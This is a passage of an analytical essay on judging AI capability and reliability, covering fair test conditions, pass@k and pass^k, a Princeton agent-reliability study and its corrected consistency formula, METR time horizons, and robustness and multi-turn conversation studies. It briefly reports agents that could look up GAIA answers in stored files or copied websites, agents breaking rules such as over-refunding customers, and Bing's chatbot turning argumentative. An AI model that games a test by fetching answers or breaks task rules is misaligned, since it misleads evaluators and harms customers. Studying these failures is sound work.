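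Sosa thinks that when the cyclist Lance Armstrong used drugs to enhance his performance, the resulting disposition to win was not a competence. Carter notes that this can't apply to every drug that helps, because an antidepressant may only restore someone to normal health. For people, we can often distinguish restoring a normal state from going beyond it. A language model has no normal state of health, so we need another way to distinguish revealing a capability from supplying one.

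### A test for fair conditions

Carter imagines a benevolent demon who causes someone to believe something true. The person would end up with that belief whatever their own abilities were, so they deserve no credit for it. By the same reasoning, if a change in conditions would also let someone without the skill succeed, the change supplied what was missing. For example, a lamp does not help a person who knows nothing about vases to spot a forgery, but a catalogue that lists every forgery in the room helps anyone who can read.

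This suggests three questions to ask after a failure:

1. Does the system succeed on fresh examples when we remove the suspected obstacle and change nothing else?
2. Would the same change also let a system without the skill succeed?
3. Does the claim we are testing cover the conditions in which the system failed?

The conditions excuse the failure only if the answers to the three questions are yes, no and no, in that order. We should answer the third question before we see the results. Otherwise, a developer could exclude any conditions in which the system failed.

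Kevin's failure to judge vases in a dark room does not count against his capability, because he succeeds when the light is on, the light would not help a novice, and nobody claimed that he could judge vases in the dark. If he is untrained, his failure without the catalogue does count, because the catalogue would let any other novice succeed too. A six-month course might also let him succeed, but like the catalogue, it would do so by supplying the skill he lacks.

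Whether the tired judge's failure counts against him depends on which capability we claim he has. A night's sleep restores his accuracy and would not turn a novice into an expert, so his failure doesn't count against the claim that he can spot forgeries. It does count against the claim that he can inspect vases for a customs office at the end of a twelve-hour night shift, because that claim includes working while tired.

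### When a reworded question causes a failure

Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 sums right when we ask "What is 23 + 34?" and so on. When we ask "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", it gets only 40 right, all of which it also got right the first time. (These numbers are invented.)

Suppose a model scores lower on sums written without a plus sign, and putting the sign back raises its score to 80%. We still need to test it on new sums written with the sign. If it does badly on those, it may have memorised the old ones in their usual wording. If it gets 80% of the new sums right too, the plus sign reveals something the model can do, because the sign would not help a model that can't add.

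Whether the failures count depends on the claim. The model's trouble with "sum" doesn't show that it can't add, just as an accountant who can't understand a question in Mandarin can still add. But the trouble does count against the claim that the model can answer customers' questions about totals, because customers will use the word "sum".

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test treats the same results differently. It counts an output as an attempt only if the output stays the same when we change the wording. The model's answers to 40 of the sums changed from right to wrong, so the test excludes them. Suppose that the model repeated the same wrong answer for five of the 20 sums it got wrong with both wordings, gave different wrong answers to the other 15, and always changed its answer when we changed the numbers. That leaves 45 attempts, of which 40 were right, a success rate of 89%. This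 is higher than the model's success rate with either wording, because the test excludes most of its failures.

Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when few outputs count as attempts, and in this example the test discards 55 out of 100. They also don't present the test as the only way to tell whether a model is trying. Still, the example shows that the test, read strictly, makes stability a condition for counting as an attempt, so it excludes a right answer that would change with the wording.

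My three questions would be the wrong tool for some cases too, so it helps to see where they stop working.

 

Suppose a model is asked, "Anna has 23 apples and buys 34 more, five of them green. How many apples does she have?" It subtracts the five, but answers correctly when the green apples are left out. This failure counts against the model's mathematical reasoning, because deciding which numbers matter is part of solving the problem. Leaving out the detail does that part for the model, so a system that could add but could not recognise irrelevant information would also succeed. The failure doesn't count against the model's ability to add, since the extra detail was an obstacle to showing it. Calling a model "good at maths" leaves unclear which capability is meant. In translation, almost any change of wording changes the task.

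Hints cause a different difficulty, because they can both reveal a capability and supply part of it. Suppose that a reminder to carry the one raises a half-trained model's score from 10% to 40%, and raises the score of the model we are testing from 50% to 90%. The reminder clearly taught the weaker model something or helped it use what it had half learned, and the same may be true of the stronger one. We can't subtract one gain from the other and conclude that 30 of the stronger model's 40 points were supplied and 10 revealed, because we have no reason to expect that the hint is worth the same to both models.

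## How consistent AI systems are when a task is repeated

In the examples of Kevin's dark room and the missing plus sign, the conditions changed. But an agent can also get a task right on one run and wrong on the next with the same instruction, tools and data. There is then no obstacle to remove, so the only way to find out what the agent can do is to run the task many times and count how often it succeeds.

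### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Researchers count in two ways. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Testers usually average each of them over all the tasks in a benchmark. If a system has a chance p of solving a given task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

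pass^k = p^k

Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds on 80% of its attempts. System A solves eight of the tasks every time and the other two never, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.8. System B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

These are the two extremes for an average of 80%. For any given average, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when the system has the same chance of success on every task. The two measures are equal only when the system either always or never solves each task.

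Which system has more capability depends on whether the user can try again, as it did with the steady and erratic agents that both passed 24 of 40 attempts. B may be the better choice even for a user who can't tell which attempt was right. If the user runs it five times and takes the majority answer, B will be right about 94% of the time on every task, and over 99% with 15 runs. Voting doesn't help A, because it gives the same result every time. But a firm that lets a system refund customers' money can't take a majority vote after the money has been sent, so it would pick A, as long as it could find out which eight tasks A can do.

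The requirement view doesn't settle which system can do more tasks either, because the answer depends on the success rate required. If having a capability requires an 80% success rate, B can do ten tasks and A can do eight. If it requires 95%, A can still do eight, but B can do none. The two systems are equal if judged by their average success rate over the tasks.

In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a few runs. If an agent passes four runs out of five, the better estimate of its pass^2 is 0.6, because both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs. Putting 0.8 into the formula instead gives 0.64, which is slightly too high.

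### Fifteen models, two benchmarks, five runs

Rabanser and colleagues have run such repetitions on a large scale. The latest version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps of web browsing, calculation or reading files. People answer them correctly more than 90% of the time. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

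Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the tests used a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word fragment, and at zero the model always picks the fragment with the highest score. The five runs could still differ, because small rounding differences occur depending on how busy the provider's computers are, and one different fragment early on can change an agent's later steps. Developers often use a higher temperature to get better answers, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these.

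The study's twelve metrics fall into four groups. The last column below gives the lowest and highest scores of the 15 agents over both benchmarks. These scores come from the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated runs all pass or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
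| Consistency | Kinds of action | whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | whether runs take them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | whether successful runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | accuracy when data formats and tool names change | 0.82–1.00 |
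| Robustness | Prompts | accuracy when the request has different wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | how close each stated confidence is to the outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
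| Safety | Harm severity | how mild the violations are when there are any | 0.39–0.88 |

An overall reliability score averages the first three groups and excludes safety, so that the average doesn't hide a few disastrous failures. The agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

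### The formula for consistency

An earlier version of the study had a mistake in its most important metric. To score a task's outcome consistency, the formula took the variance of the runs, a measure of how much they differ, and divided it by the largest variance possible at that success rate. It then subtracted the result from 1. With K runs and a share p of successes, this comes to

1 − [K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − K/(K − 1)

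The success rate cancels out of the formula. For five runs with mixed outcomes, the result is always 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the formula turned negative scores into 0. An agent that passed a task four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that passed it twice, and only tasks with five identical outcomes scored above 0. Four readers independently noticed the problem.

Princeton blames the factor K/(K − 1), a standard correction for estimating variance from a small sample. But removing only that factor would still give 1 − 1 = 0 for every task with mixed outcomes. The new version works because it also divides by 1/4, the largest variance possible at any success rate p. The result is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)², the formula Rabanser and colleagues now use.

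The old formula was meant to keep accuracy out of the consistency score. The new one can't do that, because on a pass-or-fail task the success rate fixes the variance. If m is an agent's average success rate over all tasks, and V is the variance of its success rates from one task to another, its consistency score is

(2m − 1)² + 4V

System A scores 1 and System B scores 0.36, the lowest possible score for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. At an average success rate of 50%, the lowest possible score is 0. An agent that rarely succeeds also has a high minimum, because failing almost every time counts as consistent.

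Luck also raises scores a little when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task should score 0, but it will sometimes pass or fail all five runs by chance, and its average score will be 0.2.

### How often the outcome changes

According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. Over five runs, a task with mixed outcomes scores 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. The highest score, 0.84, therefore means that outcomes varied on between 17% and 25% of the tasks, and the lowest, 0.58, means that they varied on between 44% and 66%.

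Four agents tie for the top score of 0.84. Three of them have accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2%. The fourth is the least accurate agent in the study, at 12.9%, and it failed so often that its score could not have been lower than 0.55. The agents with 79.2% and 12.9% accuracy differ more than their equal scores suggest if we measure how far each gets from its own minimum to a perfect 1. The first gets roughly 76% of the way and the second roughly 64%, calculated from rounded scores.

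Faulty tests can also make an agent look consistent. While checking their set-up, the researchers found that their agent failed every GAIA task with a certain kind of spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Those failures were consistent but had nothing to do with the models. The agent could also reach the right answers, either in a file stored alongside the question or on websites that host copies of GAIA. An agent that looks up the answer each time is consistent, but like the Kevin who memorised the vases, it doesn't have the ability that the test is meant to measure. The latest version fixes the software problem and blocks the routes to the answers that the researchers found.

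The agents mostly used the same kinds of action from run to run, such as searching, reading and calculating, but in a different order. The difference in order matters to anyone who has to review or undo an agent's work, even if the result is right.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate, but small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. They suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. This is plausible, though some of the pattern may come from small models that fail consistently. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

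### Broken tools and casual requests

The researchers calculated the robustness scores by changing one thing at a time and dividing the new accuracy by the old. To test robustness to faults, they made tools time out or return errors. For changes in the environment, they altered the format of the data, for example by changing "14:00" to "2:00 PM" or renaming the field for a flight number. For wording, they had another model rewrite each request as if typed in a hurry, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, while keeping all the information.

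Most agents coped well with faults and changes of format. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. The test triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls, but according to the published outline of its code, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers warn that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

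Rewording the request hurt performance more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when the request was phrased casually. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, probably because an agent can take only a limited number of actions on an airline booking, and one that slightly misreads the request still chooses the right action. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on that search.

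The GAIA scores also include agents with one kind of stability but not the other. One agent, which scored 34.4%, lost no accuracy to faults, format changes or rewording. But its outcome consistency of 0.58 is the joint lowest, so it could not be relied on to solve the same question twice. The agent with 12.9% accuracy ties for the highest consistency but has the lowest robustness to rewording, 0.66.

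An erratic agent would be much easier to use if it could detect its own failures. System B could then report which tasks it was unsure about and leave those, one in five, to a person. The researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Recent models are better calibrated, so an agent claiming 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. But they still can't tell their successes from their failures very well. The discrimination score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best agent scored 0.75.

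The safety scores depend on the judgement of another AI model, GPT-4o, which checked the record of each run for broken rules. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Two OpenAI releases allow a fairly direct comparison. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for the December 2025 model with extended reasoning off. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for that model's April 2026 successor. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled, from 33.2% to 62.8%, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60.

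| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench: way from minimum to 1 | 79% | 74% |
| GAIA: accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: way from minimum to 1 | 53% | 57% |

Adjusted for accuracy, GPT-5.5 is slightly less consistent than GPT-5.2 on one benchmark and slightly more consistent on the other. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, neither difference is strong evidence. GPT-5.5 solves far more tasks than GPT-5.2 did, but there is no clear sign that its results vary less than its accuracy would predict.

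Other kinds of stability did improve. GPT-5.2 lost 13% of its accuracy on τ-bench when requests were worded casually and 38% on GAIA when tools failed, while GPT-5.5 lost none in either case. The Princeton researchers conclude that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, but that depends on which predecessor is used for comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for overall reliability, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, and nearly all of the gain came from robustness.

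None of the models in the study is newer than May 2026. Lia and Dipta's errand tests, which include later models, suggest that inconsistency shrinks when a model is close to the top of a benchmark. In the clean apps, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were on errands that it never completed in four attempts, which makes it more like System A than System B. In the disturbed apps, it passed 29.5% of the time. If it had had that same chance on every errand, it would have solved about 75% of them at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 44.0%.

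### Objections to measuring reliability separately

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider several ways they could be wrong, including that their choice of metrics is arbitrary. They reply that aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing each arrived at much the same four concerns. They also say they chose the metrics before running any experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

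This is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the particular formulas are right. The mistake in the consistency formula shows how much can depend on them. The blog post, published before the correction, gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, well below the current range. It also says that gains in accuracy don't automatically raise the reliability scores, which is only partly true of the corrected version. Above 50% accuracy, the minimum consistency score rises with accuracy. Predictability also tends to rise, since an agent that always reports full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. So if reliability lags even among accurate models, the lag is probably real. Below 50%, the minimum consistency score falls as accuracy rises, so a model that improves from 15% to 45% can lose consistency merely because it fails less often.

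Another objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. This is true at 100% accuracy, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues answer that agents are nowhere near that point on realistic tasks, and that below it two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can learn not to give it, while the other fails on different tasks every day. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before an agent's owner could stop worrying about reliability.

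Whether that is too strict depends on the number of tasks and how much harm a mistake does. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day makes ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. A shop could tolerate ten small errors a day, but ten wrong prescriptions a day would be unacceptable in a hospital pharmacy.

They also admit that reliability may still be improving quickly, though more slowly than accuracy. If the trend so far continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, but they present this as a guess.

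Finally, consistency isn't always a virtue. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would have a perfect score and no users.

### How small errors add up

Small risks add up over the steps of a long task, as they did over the translator's 200 sentences. If an agent gets each of 70 steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it could get only about one step in 7,000 wrong. A difference in the error rate per step that is too small to notice in a short test can therefore determine whether an agent can do a long task.

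The calculation is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. It often underestimates success on long tasks because it treats every error as permanent. An agent that writes a program can run it, see that it crashes and fix the mistake. If the agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its chance of finishing all 70 steps correctly rises from 49% to 93%.

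In practice, errors also tend to cluster, whereas the calculation assumes they are spread evenly. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now finishes about 62% of all tasks without an error. Clustered errors spoil fewer tasks because more of them fall in tasks that already contain an error.

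Dependence between steps can also make things worse. If testers measure the 1% on single steps, each started fresh, they will miss the errors that come from a long and messy history. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 became argumentative and declared love in long conversations. Testing the chatbot on one question at a time would not have revealed this behavior. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

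Researchers can't predict how an agent will do on long tasks from its success rate per step, so they have to test it on long tasks directly.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks of very different lengths, then measured how often AI agents succeeded on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

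METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. The curve gives both the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Someone who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time has to give it tasks about a fifth as long.

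These two numbers determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. If we extend the curve to a 99% success rate, the horizon shrinks to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result completely.

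These numbers also allow a rough check of whether errors compound. If GPT-5 had a constant risk of a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon is 25 minutes, so it does worse on short tasks than it would with a constant risk. But it does better on long tasks, succeeding on about 15% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon, according to the fitted curve, compared with 0.4% under a constant risk. We would expect this better performance on long tasks if agents repair some of their errors, or if some long tasks are easy for them.

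Only part of the gap between the two horizons comes from inconsistency on the same task. A good part comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. A model that solves half of all two-hour tasks every time and the other half never would have the same 50% horizon as a model that solves each of them half the time. GPT-5 is between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its pass@6 was about 0.67 and its pass^6 about 0.33. If it had had a 50% chance of success in each attempt, about 97% of the tasks would have had mixed results.

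The time horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes is near the top of this range, so a slightly lower success rate could shorten it a lot. Errors in the human timings matter less for the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic timing error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error that affects all tasks alike would not change the ratio between the two horizons.

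### The horizons of 2026

By 2026, the longest 50% horizons were too long for the tests to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and had to guess how long some of them would take people. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

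It is less clear whether dependable performance has kept up. METR says that the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) has followed a very similar trend to its 50% horizon, and expects the same at higher success rates. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the recent acceleration, thought that the two had diverged. One thought the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025. If that is right, the length of task that newer models can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can usually complete.

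Both horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons predicted from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google had found in their own everyday work. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Repeating a tidy task can't account for a difference that large, because the companies' work differs from the benchmarks in the tasks themselves, how clearly they are described and who decides whether the result is good enough.

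## How AI systems hold up when conditions change

An agent that gets a task right five times out of five may still get it wrong when the conditions around the task change. What we can infer from such a failure depends on the kind of change.

Some changes leave the method of solving a problem the same, such as rewording a sum, turning a paragraph into a list, or replacing Anna with Omar and 23 apples with 31. Anyone who understands the problem should do about as well as before, so a drop in the score suggests that the system was relying on details of the original version. Other changes bring in new kinds of cases, such as photographs from a different camera, or office work instead of exam questions. A drop here is weaker evidence that the system lacks the capability, because the new cases may be harder, but it does show how far the capability extends. The harshest changes come from an opponent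 who has studied the system and picks the conditions most likely to make it fail.

An opponent can make an average success rate almost useless. Suppose a game-playing program goes wrong in only one position in a million. It will hardly ever lose to players who don't know which position that is, but it may lose every time to a player who knows and can steer the game there.

### Equal scores and hidden differences

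*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google, explains how two models can do equally well on one test and perform differently on another. The paper calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but have learned different things.

One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at the rate

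growth rate = β − 1/D

From early case counts, we can therefore estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, an illness with β = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days spreads at a rate of 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 per day and D = 10 days. Both fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once with the shorter illness, compared with about 36% for the longer one.

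Neural networks that perform equally well under familiar conditions can perform differently under new ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. The copies all scored about 76% on ordinary test photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, their average fell to about 20% and their scores varied far more. Networks trained to grade eye disease also did equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance diverged on images from a new type of camera.

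Nobody chose these differences, and the ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one copy to another. If a hospital had bought one, how well it handled a new camera would have depended on luck. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check directly for the kinds of robustness a user will need.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested the effect of changing a problem without changing the method for solving it. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the same 100-question exam.

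Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as we would expect if they had seen the originals in training. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between versions of the exam. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best version than on its worst.

That gap is no larger than random slips would produce. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 exams will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap therefore doesn't show that some versions of the exam were especially difficult, but it does show that the model lacked a dependable method for at least some templates. With one for every template, it would have solved each problem in all 50 versions or in none.

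Irrelevant details lowered scores much more. Adding a remark like the one about the green apples cut scores by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

Models from 2025 still perform well when only the wording of a problem changes. As a control for a different experiment, Laban and colleagues broke GSM8K problems into short statements and gave each model the whole list in one message. All 15 models scored within 3.4 points of their results on the original wording, and five did slightly better. Across all six tasks in the study, the models kept an average of 95.1% of their original performance, though three of the weakest kept only 86% to 92%.

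By 2026, rewording a question caused problems mainly for some systems that search a collection of documents and give the model what they find. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a certain film's director. When the questions became lists of clues, the largest model from each of four developers kept 94.3% of its performance on average. But some search methods match the text of the question closely, so a new wording can bring back the wrong documents. The model then gives a worse answer even if it can handle both wordings equally well.

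These rewordings kept the original names and numbers, so they don't repeat the whole Apple test. They also didn't make requests vaguer or sloppier, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their hurried messages. But they do show that a well-organised change of format lowers a good model's performance very little.

### A task spread over several messages

Models have much more trouble with the same statements when they arrive one at a time. In one problem used by Laban and colleagues, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his hourly rate, the target of 60 and, finally, the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably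 say three hours.

The researchers divided 600 instructions from existing benchmarks in this way. The tasks were writing short programs, querying databases, giving commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per message. The model being tested could answer, ask a question or wait. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal. Each model did every task ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations in total.

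Every model did worse on almost every task when the information arrived in pieces over a conversation, with an average loss of 39%. This happened even though the scoring favoured the conversations, since it counted the best answer a model gave at any point, while a model that got everything at once had only one attempt. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.2% with the original wording, 89.3% when it got the reworded statements all at once as a list, and 64.3% when it got the same statements in conversation, so the rewording can't explain the loss.

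(The 39% is an average of relative losses, in which every task counts equally. A fall from 10.6 to 5.3 on a difficult task therefore counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45 on an easy one.)

Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused a large drop in performance. The two models that reasoned at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

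### Lost aptitude or added unreliability?

Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into lower aptitude (the 90th-percentile score) and greater unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles). In conversation, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Averaged over the 15 models, the 90th-percentile score fell from 76 to 65 and the 10th-percentile score fell from 53 to 15.

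"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" concludes that models lose some aptitude in conversation but mostly become unreliable. This fits the separate-property view, since the models could often still do the tasks in their best runs. But the result depends partly on how the paper measures the two properties. Aptitude is a model's 90th percentile score across repeated runs, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Four of the six tasks are scored either 100 or 0, for right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in eight of ten runs when it gets everything at once, but in only two of ten in conversation. In both cases its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th percentile is 0, so its measured aptitude and unreliability stay the same even though it succeeds a quarter as often.

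If the model had started at ten out of ten, the same fall to two would count entirely as added unreliability, because aptitude drops only when success becomes very rare. So the small loss of aptitude shows that most of the tasks remained possible for the models, but not that their ability was nearly intact.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, shrank the gap between good and bad runs by at least half when the model got everything in one message. In conversation, the gap stayed at around 30 points or more. As with agents, small early differences grow as a conversation goes on.

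Repeating the information helped somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93.0% on four of the tasks with the full instruction and 59.1% in conversation. When the user repeated all the earlier information in every message, it scored 65.3%. When the user instead restated everything at the end and asked for one more try, it scored 76.6%. That last message contained all the information, as the full instruction did, but the conversation also included the model's earlier attempts.

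### Newer models in conversation

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) tested five models on the six tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores were lower in conversation than with the full instruction by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with the full instruction, but Luna's score fell the least.

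The tests differ too much to compare Luna's 13.7-point drop with the much larger drops of 2025. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study and 19 in the repeat, which used a temperature of zero and marked only the final answer. Within the repeat, Luna's drop was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, a modest improvement for a model two years newer.

The losses are smaller in document search. Handa and Azad simulated 1.5 million conversations and found an average loss of 11.7% when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, while the best runs held up fairly well. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation.

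The length of a conversation is probably not the main cause, since all the original tasks were short enough for the models to read easily. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models can use evidence from much earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 kept 94% of its initially correct answers deep into a long exchange, although several open-weight models got much worse. GPT-5 can apparently remember what someone said, but it may still struggle when their next message requires a different answer.

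Li and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from a model's own earlier replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores for commands to other software rose by 22 points, but programming scores fell by 13, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful to build on. On the tasks marked right or wrong, the change fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail.

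Some of those rescues were probably luck, since rerunning a failed conversation sometimes works. To check, the researchers also had one model rewrite only its last reply in 40 conversations. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 36 points more than rewriting alone. So a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse, though the researchers mostly picked conversations that had gone badly.

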